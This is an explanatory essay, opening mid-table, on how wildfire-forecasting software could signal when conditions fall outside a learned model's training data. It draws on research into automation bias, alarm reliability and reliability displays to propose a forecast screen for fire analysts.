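| Apply a threshold of 0.5 | 0.24 | "Will not burn" | The ground has about a one in four chance of burning |
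| Draw the perimeter | Square pixels | A smooth line | How coarse the forecast is |

The network needs a value for every input, so any missing value has to be filled in. Clipping prevents the extrapolation that made the wind model almost certain of the wrong answer. Averaging the five copies' outputs usually improves a forecast, and crews need a line they can plan around. But the program would draw the same map for the gale as for a day when all five copies gave 0.24, so the map doesn't show how much the copies disagree. In the gale, that disagreement accounts for more than half of the uncertainty about whether the ground will burn.

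A novelty score won't help if the program calculates it after cleaning the inputs. The true wind is 11.3 standard deviations above the training average, but clipping reduces this to 4, the same as the windiest day in the record. The broken station's filled-in wind is exactly average, so the place with no data looks the most ordinary. Both the clipped and filled-in values pass a range check.

Even a score based on the raw readings can't warn the operator unless it reaches the screen. Suppose the model writes a file with only one value for each pixel, 1 for burned and 0 for unburned. The mapping program then can't display the score, and the warning ends up in a log that only the developers read. BehavePlus has a milder version of this problem, because its wind-limit warning appears only if the user selects that output.

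To preserve the warning, the file would need to mark filled and clipped values and store the novelty score and the ensemble spread. A later program can't recover this information if an earlier one discards it, whereas it can ignore any fields it doesn't use.

### What fire software displays

BehavePlus can show how a forecast depends on its inputs, but the user has to request the comparison. *Current status and future needs of the BehavePlus Fire Modeling System* (Andrews, 2013) describes version 5, which Behave7 has since replaced. Version 5 contains more than 40 deterministic models, so one set of inputs always gives one answer. The program encourages users to enter a range of values and compare the results in a table or graph. One example plots the rate of spread in two types of fuel as the midflame wind rises from 0 to 10 km/h. An analyst who thinks the wind is between 5 and 8 km/h can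 read off the rate of spread at each of those wind speeds.

Such a graph accounts for uncertainty about the wind but not for error in the equation, because each line still gives a single fire speed for any given wind.

It is harder to see on a map how the results depend on the inputs. FARSITE and FlamMap use essentially the same models as BehavePlus, but Andrews notes that the modelling at each pixel is less evident, and that cause and effect are hard to trace among thousands of calculations. She suggests running BehavePlus alongside them to examine one input at a time.

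BehavePlus also has no default input values, because its designers felt that users should think about each one. A tool in WFDSS, the US decision-support system for wildfires, fetches the forecast wind automatically. WFDSS links several programs and data sources behind one interface, which is convenient but adds places where a warning could be lost.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a mostly reliable automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its advice even when their instruments contradicted it. A fire operator could make the same errors by overlooking a spot fire because the map shows none, or by keeping a crew in place because the map shows the fire stopping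 short of them, despite what the crew can see.

A stated confidence level doesn't necessarily protect people. In an experiment from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. As a group, the participants who worked with this AI misused its advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the comparison group.

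Complacency is a related problem, in which people put less effort into monitoring a system that usually works. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues from a formal model that a more accurate AI can therefore be a worse partner. He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The applications did not make this ability obvious, so careful reading mattered. According to Ethan Mollick's account of the result, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

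### The first failure after a long run of good forecasts

When a model forecasts well on ordinary days, operators trust it more on all days, including unusual ones. According to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), trust depends on both the accuracy people observe and the accuracy they are told about. The study measured trust partly by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's.

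An old formula from Laplace shows what is wrong with carrying that trust over to a gale. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next forecast fails is

1 / (n + 2)

If a model has made *n* forecasts and all were good, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 good forecasts, that chance is about 0.5%. But if none of the 200 was for a gale, the relevant *n* for a gale is 0, and the chance is 50%. The 50% reflects ignorance and is not a measured failure rate. An analyst who applies the 0.5% to a gale is relying on forecasts for days without one.

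People may make this mistake even without seeing outcomes. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments and found that people without performance information rely on a model according to how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. For a fire analyst, those cases are mostly ordinary days. An analyst would come to trust a model that correctly predicts slow spread in light wind, though its agreement on easy days is no evidence that it will be right in a gale.

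The first failure also comes with little warning. A forecast of slow spread in a gale looks like the slow-spread forecasts that were right all month, and the analyst can't compare it with the fire until the fire has moved. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an imagined landing in which an AI weather monitor misses a sudden downdraught. No alarm sounds, and by the time the crew notices, the aircraft is losing height and they have twice the work in half the time. An incident commander who learns of a fire's run from the crew in its path would be in a similar position.

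### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most experiments on AI advice use test cases like those in the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also included unfamiliar cases in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They recruited 1,296 US crowdworkers for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in the first task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in the second. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short online biography.

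The researchers trained simple linear models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on biographies of at least 281 characters. They used younger defendants and shorter biographies as the unfamiliar cases. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, chosen at random. One of the six groups had no AI help at any stage, and three saw the model's prediction for each case, with the features behind it shown in colour. Nothing on the screen marked a case as unfamiliar.

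| Task | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: model alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The figures are accuracy, and guessing would score 50% in the first two tasks. On familiar cases, people who had help from the model were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they came closer to the model's accuracy, but no form of help made them more accurate than the model by a statistically significant margin.

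In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw a prediction, so the fall doesn't show that anyone noticed a problem with the model. The model's answers to those cases may simply have been further from what people would have guessed on their own. In the reoffending task, the fall was not significant in two of the three groups that did see predictions.

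On unfamiliar pretrial cases, where the model was least reliable, all three groups that saw its predictions made the same mistakes as the model significantly more often than the group with no help. This is the study's clearest sign of automation bias.

In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model because the short biographies left them unsure. An analyst who loses a weather station in a gale might also rely on the model. But the difference was under 4 points, and crowdworkers who spent about nine minutes on the task are a poor stand-in for trained analysts. Training in mathematics and logic may help, since *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) suggests that skill in these subjects may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning.

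In *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied reliance under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input does not. A more recent online experiment, *Warnings and Endorsements*, measured how far people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, they would adjust more on unfamiliar cases. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases adjusted the two by amounts that were too similar, and their predictions were 143 to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind. The design differs too much from Liu's to count as a replication, but it isolates the difficulty an analyst would face in a season of ordinary days with one gale.

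### How analysts check a simulator

The original users of BEHAVE, the predecessor of BehavePlus, were fire behaviour analysts with long experience of fires and training in the models. Andrews notes that some users now have neither fire experience nor access to the formal courses. She writes that proper use of any fire model depends on the user recognising its limits.

When analysts adjust a simulator's inputs to match the observed fire, they usually change the fuel, because real vegetation varies widely while Rothermel's equation assumes a uniform layer. Adjusting the inputs may not work with a learned model. Suppose the wind model gives ground a 27% chance of burning in a wind of 15 m/s, but the fire is spreading quickly. The analyst suspects that the wind is stronger on the ridge than at the station and enters 25 m/s. The predicted chance of burning falls to 5%, whereas in Rothermel's equation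 a stronger wind never lowers the predicted speed. To raise the chance, the analyst would have to enter a wind weaker than the real one, and even the best choice, 8 m/s, gives only 60%.

FARSITE's users can also multiply the fire's predicted speed by a factor. Many learned models predict which pixels will burn by the next day and never calculate a speed, so their users cannot make this adjustment. Restarting such a model from the latest perimeter would not change how it responds to wind.

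Reports from crews on the fireline are useful with either kind of model. If a crew measures a stronger wind than the weather station did, the analyst can enter the crew's measurement. If the crew sees embers starting fires across a river, a FARSITE user can look up how the program models spotting and judge how far to trust the rest of the forecast. With a learned model, the analyst can add the new fires to the starting map, but can't tell whether the network learned to account for embers from its training data.

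Knowledge of a model's limits carries over least well to a neural network, which has no list of omitted processes like FARSITE's. Its developers could still publish the range of each input, the regions and years in the training data, and any condition that never varied. An analyst with that record could see that the training data included no wind above 18 m/s, even if the software gave no warning. The record would not reveal every unfamiliar combination of conditions.

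BehavePlus can help explain a FARSITE forecast because the two use the same equations. An analyst can still run it beside a learned model, but as a second opinion. If the learned model predicts hardly any spread through dry grass in a gale and BehavePlus predicts a fast run, the analyst has a reason to investigate. Agreement is less reassuring when the learned model is a surrogate for a simulator that uses the same equations as BehavePlus.

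With either kind of model, an operator can change one input and see how the forecast responds. Liu and colleagues let some participants do this, for example by altering a defendant's age to see whether the prediction changed, but it didn't reduce their agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, participants who could change inputs while making their decisions agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, yet they were more likely to call the help useful. The crowdworkers had little theory to test the responses against. An analyst who saw the chance of spread fall as the wind rose would know at once that something was wrong, so the usefulness of the check probably depends on who does it.

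### When experts trust the model too little

Experts also discount good advice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between its findings and what they already knew. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

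Distrust and complacency can occur together. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. An analyst could likewise ignore a good forecast one day and skip the checks on another.

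A fire agency has reason to worry about both. If a learned model forecasts well on most days, an analyst who often overrides it will make those forecasts worse, and may evacuate a town that was never in danger. In a record gale outside the model's training data, the analyst's experience is not a safe substitute, because the analyst has probably never seen such a gale.

Suppose the model forecasts a run of 2 kilometres on both an ordinary day and the day of the gale. The fire runs 2 kilometres on the ordinary day and 8 in the gale. An analyst who adds 50% to every forecast predicts 3 kilometres both times, which is too far on the ordinary day and far too short in the gale. Doubling every forecast to 4 kilometres makes the ordinary day's error worse and still covers only half the run in the gale. No fixed margin works for both days, so the analyst needs to know which kind of day it is.

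## What the screen should show when normal conditions no longer apply

A warning on the screen could alert an analyst when winds are outside the range of the model's training data, and the analyst could then check the forecast more closely than usual. But people stop acting on a warning that is usually false, so designers need to consider first how often it would appear and how often it would be right.

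### How many warnings are right

Imagine an agency that runs 1,000 forecasts in a season, 10 of them truly outside the training conditions. Its detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar forecasts and, by mistake, 5% of the familiar ones. It raises about 58 warnings, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are right. In general,

share of warnings that are right = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

where *b* is the share of forecasts that are unfamiliar, *h* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

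| Season and detector | Forecasts outside | Detection | False-alarm rate | Warnings | Right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary season | 10 | 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% | 1 |
| Ordinary season, better detector | 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 14 | 65% | 1 |
| Ordinary season, original detector with a stricter threshold | 10 | 64% | 0.5% | 11 | 56% | 4 |
| Exceptional season, original detector | 200 | 90% | 5% | 220 | 82% | 20 |

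As the third row shows, an agency that sets a stricter threshold on the same detector gets fewer false alarms but also loses real warnings. The 64% is based on the assumption that the novelty scores of familiar and unfamiliar forecasts follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

Under that assumption, even the original detector has an AUROC of 0.98, far better than anything wildfire researchers have reported. The best result described earlier, 0.809, was for identifying wrong forecasts rather than unfamiliar ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.809 would have to flag about half of the familiar forecasts to catch 90% of the unfamiliar ones, and fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

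Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, notes that there is no guidance on where to set such a threshold beyond assuming that people weigh misses and false alarms equally. Equal weights make little sense for fire, because a late evacuation costs far more than an hour of an analyst's time. If a check would prevent the whole loss, a warning that is right 15% of the time is worth checking whenever that loss is more than 6.5 times the cost of the check. On cost alone, then, the agency could accept 58 warnings, but only if the analyst still checks them after the fortieth false alarm.

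### What false alarms do to the response

People tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The others answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

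Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people. Participants ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, which moved the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%, just as a bad season does in the table above.

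In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, participants answered about 16% of them by the second half of the session. When 70% or more were true, they answered nearly all. Ignoring the unreliable alarm was reasonable under the rules, because participants lost the same number of points for missing a true alarm as for answering a false one.

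The second experiment let participants open a display that always showed a container's true state. Checking it took about eight seconds and interrupted their other task. Participants almost never ignored alarms, even in the group whose alarms were 90% false, and that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. However, in the groups where at most half the alarms were true, participants did less of the other task, sending about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

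A longer check, of about 14 seconds, changed this pattern little, but a third task changed it more. With the third task, participants for whom 10% of alarms were true ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%.

A fire analyst on a bad afternoon is closer to that last group, because the analyst has several jobs at once. The analyst also lacks a display that always shows the truth, and can call the fireline to confirm the wind but has no way to confirm tomorrow's perimeter. The finding that a warning keeps people's attention better when they can check it quickly probably does carry over, so the means of checking should sit beside the warning.

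Evidence from working air traffic controllers supports this. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true ones and showed no sign of ignoring them. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the radar picture, which may be why their responses suffered little from a false-alarm rate that undermined students' responses in the laboratory.

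Real systems can be much worse than that. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 alerts at one West African control centre over 11 months were false.

Telling people how likely an event is may help them more than reducing false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 students took part, salting cost $1,000 a night, and an unsalted frost cost $5,000. Students followed the advice less and earned less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, though the effect was moderate. Adding the probability of frost improved compliance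 and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also finds that recommendations given without a probability are more prone to the cry-wolf effect, and that a forecast with both keeps most of the benefit of each. A fire screen could therefore show beside each warning how often such warnings have been right, for example "about 1 in 6 of these warnings proves right". The agency would have to log outcomes to calculate that figure, and update it in a season like the one in the table's last row, when the same warning is right four times in five.

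### Two separate questions on the screen

Whether a fire is dangerous is a separate question from whether conditions resemble those the model was trained on. Danger is a reason to move crews and residents, while unfamiliar conditions are a reason to check the forecast.

| | Conditions like the training data | Conditions unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | A still, damp morning in summer | A calm winter day, colder and drier than any in the record |
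| High danger | A hot, windy day of a kind the model has seen often | A record gale over dry grass |

A screen that merges danger and unfamiliarity into one score can hide the warning when the operator needs it. In a dry gale of 40 m/s, the invented wind model gives a 0.25% chance of spread. Averaging "very low danger" with "very unfamiliar" could then produce a moderate score. The danger rating should therefore come from measured wind and dryness, or from an index built on them, and never from the learned forecast whose reliability is in question.

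Merging the danger and model warnings also makes correct model warnings look like false alarms. An analyst who takes the model warning as a sign of fierce fire will count one on a calm winter day as false, even though the detector was right that conditions were unfamiliar. One way to separate the two is to reserve colour on the map for danger, show the model's status in a fixed strip of text, and hatch the area the model warning covers. None of the experiments described here tested this separation, so the suggestion rests on reasoning about false alarms, not on test results.

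### The input that left the range, and the nearest past fires

A "low reliability" message alone gives the analyst nothing to check. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* proposes alerts that tell a doctor when a patient's values fall outside the ranges in the training data, as a "cognitive speedbump" to prompt independent checking. The paper presents no test of these alerts with users. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* shows a case's uncertainty score beside the minimum, maximum and interquartile distances in the training data, so that a reader can see whether a score such as 3.2 is unusual.

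For fire, physical units would work better than a score. The strip could read "Wind 25 m/s. Highest in training 18 m/s. Middle half of training days 4 to 8 m/s." An analyst can check the wind speed against a crew's hand-held meter in a few minutes. If a combination of conditions triggered the warning, the strip could read "No training day this cold was this dry."

A separate alarm for each input would bring the false alarms back. DailyWildfireCAN, the Canadian collection described earlier, has 33 input layers. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaving its normal band on a familiar day, at least one would do so on 28% of those days. It is safer to trigger the warning from a single combined score and list the two or three inputs that contributed most.

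Showing the most similar past fires would help analysts spot a problem that the ranges can't reveal. For the wind model, the training days closest to a dry gale had winds of 16 to 18 m/s, and all of them were wet. An analyst who sees "nearest days: rain within 24 hours" beside a forecast of slow spread can tell why the forecast is bad without knowing anything about neural networks. However, there is always a nearest fire, even when it differs greatly from the current one, so the panel has to show the differences as prominently as the similarities to avoid making unusual conditions look familiar.

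A fluent written explanation may do the same damage. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked two language models, standing in for human users, to judge whether predictions were reliable. On unfamiliar cases, they were right 30% of the time without a written explanation and 15% with one. On ordinary cases, they were right 95% of the time without one and 98% with one. Without an explanation, one model was right on 55% of unfamiliar cases and the other on only 5%, and people may behave differently from both. Still, the result favours showing a measured value and a range over a paragraph of reasons.

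### A second forecast and a record of recent errors

A physics-based forecast beside the learned one gives the analyst something to compare, but the way people choose between conflicting sources is less reassuring. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 pilots about conflicting information in the cockpit. Weather conflicts were the most common, typically between a certified instrument and an uncertified app. Most pilots acted on the certified source, because they trusted it, because their training and rules required it, and because it showed the greater hazard.

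These are pilots' own accounts, but fire analysts have similar reasons to side with the official tool or with the worse forecast. Siding with the worse forecast is cautious, but it would mean evacuating towns that were in no danger, and it fails if both forecasts are too low. The screen can help by listing what the two forecasts have in common. If both use the same forecast wind, their agreement is no evidence that the wind is right. The physics-based forecast also needs its own status strip, because the wind in a gale can be stronger than any in which its equations have been tested.

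The screen should show recent forecast error next to the forecasts, as a plain ratio such as "over the last three hours, the fire ran 1.7 times as far as forecast". It should also show the number of past forecasts made in comparable conditions, which would be zero in a record gale.

There is little evidence that people use such a record well. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support on 108 people making meal decisions for diabetes, 18 per kind. One kind was a chart of how the AI and the user had each performed over time. The abstract lists it among the features that significantly improved accuracy, but the p-value in the results is 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

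### Constant status or occasional alarm

Designers disagree on whether to show a system's reliability all the time. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, summarises both positions. Okamura and Yamada (2020) recommend cues only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting, and found that any such cue worked better than none. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence and its recent trend. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. The group with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than the group that knew only the aid's overall reliability.

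*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a 2013 driving-simulator experiment by Beller and colleagues, compared drivers who saw a symbol when the automated system was uncertain with drivers who had no such symbol. All of them did other tasks while the car drove itself, and each used both a more reliable and a less reliable system. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet rated it as more trustworthy.

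Both results suggest that people can use a reliability signal while busy with something else, and this is probably also true at a fire desk. The timescale may be different, though. Drivers and pilots can tell within seconds whether the signal was right by looking at the road or feeling the aircraft move, while an analyst may have to wait for the next satellite pass.

A fire screen could combine the two positions, with a small strip that is always visible and an interruption only when its state changes. Four states would cover the cases described so far:

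| State | When it appears | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| No novelty found | The combined score is ordinary | None |
| Near the edge | Few training examples are comparable | None, but the strip changes |
| Outside the record | The score passes the threshold | Sound and message |
| Cannot check | Readings are missing, or software filled them in | Message |

Graded alarms of this kind have some support. Manzey and colleagues recommend them where people can't verify an alarm, and cite experiments in which such alarms improved decisions. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, concludes that the benefits of graded alarms need more research.

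The first state's wording matters because people learn to trust silence. In the second chemical-plant experiment, participants hardly ever checked green lights when the lights were correct 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of them when they were correct 93% of the time. For the invented agency, silence is correct 99.9% of the time in an ordinary season and 97.4% in the exceptional one. Analysts would have little reason to question it in either season, even though there are 20 missed cases in the exceptional season instead of one.

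Some novelty detectors perform worse than chance. *PolypSAM-Open* describes a standard model for finding growths during colonoscopy, whose novelty score had an AUROC of 0.43 on surgical instruments, where 0.5 is chance. The score tended to rate the instruments as more familiar than real polyps, and the model drew neat outlines around them. A green tick from such a detector would mislead the operator. "No novelty found" is a more accurate label, and the strip could also list what the detector cannot detect, such as burning houses or a shortage of crews.

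### Whether to show a forecast the model should not be making

Software can show an unreliable forecast with a warning or withhold it. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". PolypSAM-Open is designed to raise a flag instead of showing a doubtful polyp outline.

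*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment on people. The task was to tell whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model handled the easy images and deferred the hardest 1% to people. The researchers showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 online participants, and varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they saw the model's guess. The researchers chose the images so that this guess was right exactly half the time.

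| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures show participants' accuracy, and the right-hand column is calculated from the averages the paper reports. Telling participants that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, while showing them its guess reduced it. When the guess was wrong, participants who saw it without the deferral message were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance.

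Bondi and colleagues explain the harm by noting that people already tended to agree with the model on images it got right, so its guess could add little there. People agreed with it less on images it got wrong, so the guess could mislead them more. The researchers suspect the deferral message helped because people expected a hard image and concentrated.

The model had low confidence on the deferred images, but a learned fire model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. A confident forecast may influence people more than the uncertain guesses did, which would strengthen the case for hiding it. But a forecast for unfamiliar weather is sometimes good, as GraphCast's was for the rain in Dubai, and an agency that hides every such forecast will lose some useful ones. Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with the data, the task and the users' expertise. Two wildlife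 experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message, though the rest of their results differed slightly.

A compromise is to hide the learned forecast until the analyst has entered an estimate, and then reveal it. The forecast then can't influence the analyst's initial estimate, but the analyst can still use it afterwards. This takes longer, and none of these experiments tested it on fire forecasts. The map must also mark any area where a forecast is missing with hatching and the words "no learned forecast", because a blank area looks like a forecast of no spread.

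Displaying the model's confidence could mislead an analyst in unfamiliar conditions, even if it seems an easier solution and helps on ordinary days. A ReLU network's confidence can rise as the wind moves beyond the recorded range, so the analyst could trust the forecast most in a gale. In the diabetes experiment, participants' accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004) when they could see the AI's confidence and their own. They needed the help, because when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right. But every participant answered each question alone, then with the AI, then with the extra support, so seeing the question a third time may explain some of the gain. The experiment also did not include unfamiliar cases.

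The remaining option is to widen the forecast range, which keeps a usable number on the screen. But the width is hard to choose when the calibration data contain no comparable fires. If someone has simply doubled the range, the screen should label it "analyst's judgement".

### Naming the next step

If a warning names no action, a busy operator has to work one out. Whether the software should issue an instruction depends on how often it will be wrong. In a simulator study of icing encounters, Sarter compared status displays, which told pilots what was happening, with command displays, which told them what to do. Pilots handled the ice better when either display gave accurate information. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter concluded that status displays may be preferable unless an aid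 is perfectly reliable.

For alarms that people can't check and whose misses could be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues instead favour requiring people to respond every time, as airline pilots must when their collision-avoidance system sounds.

The two are compatible if the screen tells the operator only what to check. "Confirm the wind with a crew and call the duty analyst" is safe to follow even when the warning is false, because the operator loses only time. "Hold the crews on the ridge" is riskier because it relies on a fire forecast that the software has just warned may be unreliable. An agency could make the checking step compulsory and leave the tactical decision to people. This division is an inference from experiments in cockpits and simulated plants, and would need a trial at a fire desk.

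Compulsory checks need people to carry them out, and warnings about unfamiliar weather arrive together because a record windstorm puts every fire in the region outside the historical record in the same hour. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) shows how quickly people reach their limit in a simpler job. Volunteers classified objects on a simulated radar screen using a decision tree that catches 87% of hostile objects when followed correctly. Each object took 9 to 15 seconds, so a person could handle 8 to 13 in two minutes. Under heavier loads, people could make mistakes, skip steps or leave objects unclassified, so the researchers made the number of referrals depend on the operator's workload.

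If checking one fire takes 20 minutes and a storm triggers warnings for 12 fires, one analyst needs four hours to check them all. The screen should then rank the warnings, perhaps by how soon each fire could reach people. The ranking can't use the learned forecasts, which are in doubt, so it would have to use distance to houses, measured wind or the physics-based model.

### One afternoon on the proposed screen

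In a hypothetical example, a fire is burning in short, sparse grass two kilometres upwind of a town. The agency uses the invented wind model, which was trained on winds up to 18 m/s, and can also run Rothermel's equation. At noon the wind is 8 m/s. The model gives each patch just downwind of the fire a 60% chance of burning, the strip shows "No novelty found", and the analyst works as usual.

At two o'clock a front arrives, and the station measures 25 m/s winds over dry grass. The strip changes to "Outside the record" and the computer sounds an alert.

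| Part of the screen | What it shows at 2 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Fire danger | Extreme, from measured wind and dryness |
| Learned model | Outside the record: wind 25 m/s, highest in training 18 m/s |
| Nearest past days | Wind 16 to 18 m/s, all after rain |
| Learned forecast | Hidden until the analyst enters an estimate |
| Physics-based forecast | About 600 metres an hour, wind limit off; field tests in wind this strong are scarce |
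| Recent error | Last two forecasts close; none checked in wind above 18 m/s |
| Next step | Confirm wind with crew; call duty analyst |

A crew on the ridge measures wind of 24 m/s, so the alert is not a sensor fault. At the predicted 600 metres an hour, the fire would reach the town in a little over three hours. When models of this type underestimate a fire's speed, they give about half the true speed on average, so the analyst plans for a fire that could arrive in under two hours and advises evacuation. The learned forecast, which gives a 5% chance of spread, appears only after that, and the panel of past days shows why the two forecasts conflict.

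The row for the physics-based forecast includes the wind limit because, with Rothermel's original limit switched on, the same equation would predict about 12 metres of spread in an hour. The screen would then show two forecasts of almost no spread, which would appear to confirm each other.

By five o'clock the wind has dropped to 8 m/s, and the fire has reached the first houses, which begin to ignite one another. Every input to the model is now ordinary, so the novelty score falls and the detector misses the most serious change of the day. If the strip followed only the score, it would return to "No novelty found" while the fire spread through the town.

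Two features limit the damage. First, the software keeps a warning in place until someone has compared a new forecast with the fire, so the strip still reads "Outside the record". Second, the analyst can set the status by hand. When a crew radios at ten past five that houses are burning from wall to wall, the analyst changes the status to "Fuel not in model: houses", which stays until a person removes it. Without that call, the problem would first appear on the screen in the recent-error panel, after the next map of the fire at six. The software should log the episode as a missed alarm, because an agency that counts only its false alarms will keep raising the threshold.

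### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. None of these articles expressly requires a live warning when inputs leave the training range, though such a warning would be an obvious way to help people notice an anomaly.

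Fire forecasting may not fall under these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to dispatch firefighters and other emergency services or to prioritize calls to them. Software that ranks fires and assigns crews would probably qualify. A map of likely spread that an analyst reads before deciding is a harder case, and the list does not name hazard forecasting. The Act also isn't aimed at software that only follows rules written by people, so a plain implementation of Rothermel's equation would probably fall outside it, even if a learned model doing the same job fell within it.

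The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The listed uses include emergency dispatch.

European aviation guidance comes closer to the screen described here. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the operating conditions in which they have shown that a system works. They should then monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions, in both range and distribution, and record the result. The guidance applies to people seeking approval of aviation systems, so it does not bind a fire agency or its software suppliers. But a fire agency could write the same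 requirements into a purchase contract, and also require the result to appear on the analyst's screen as well as in the log.
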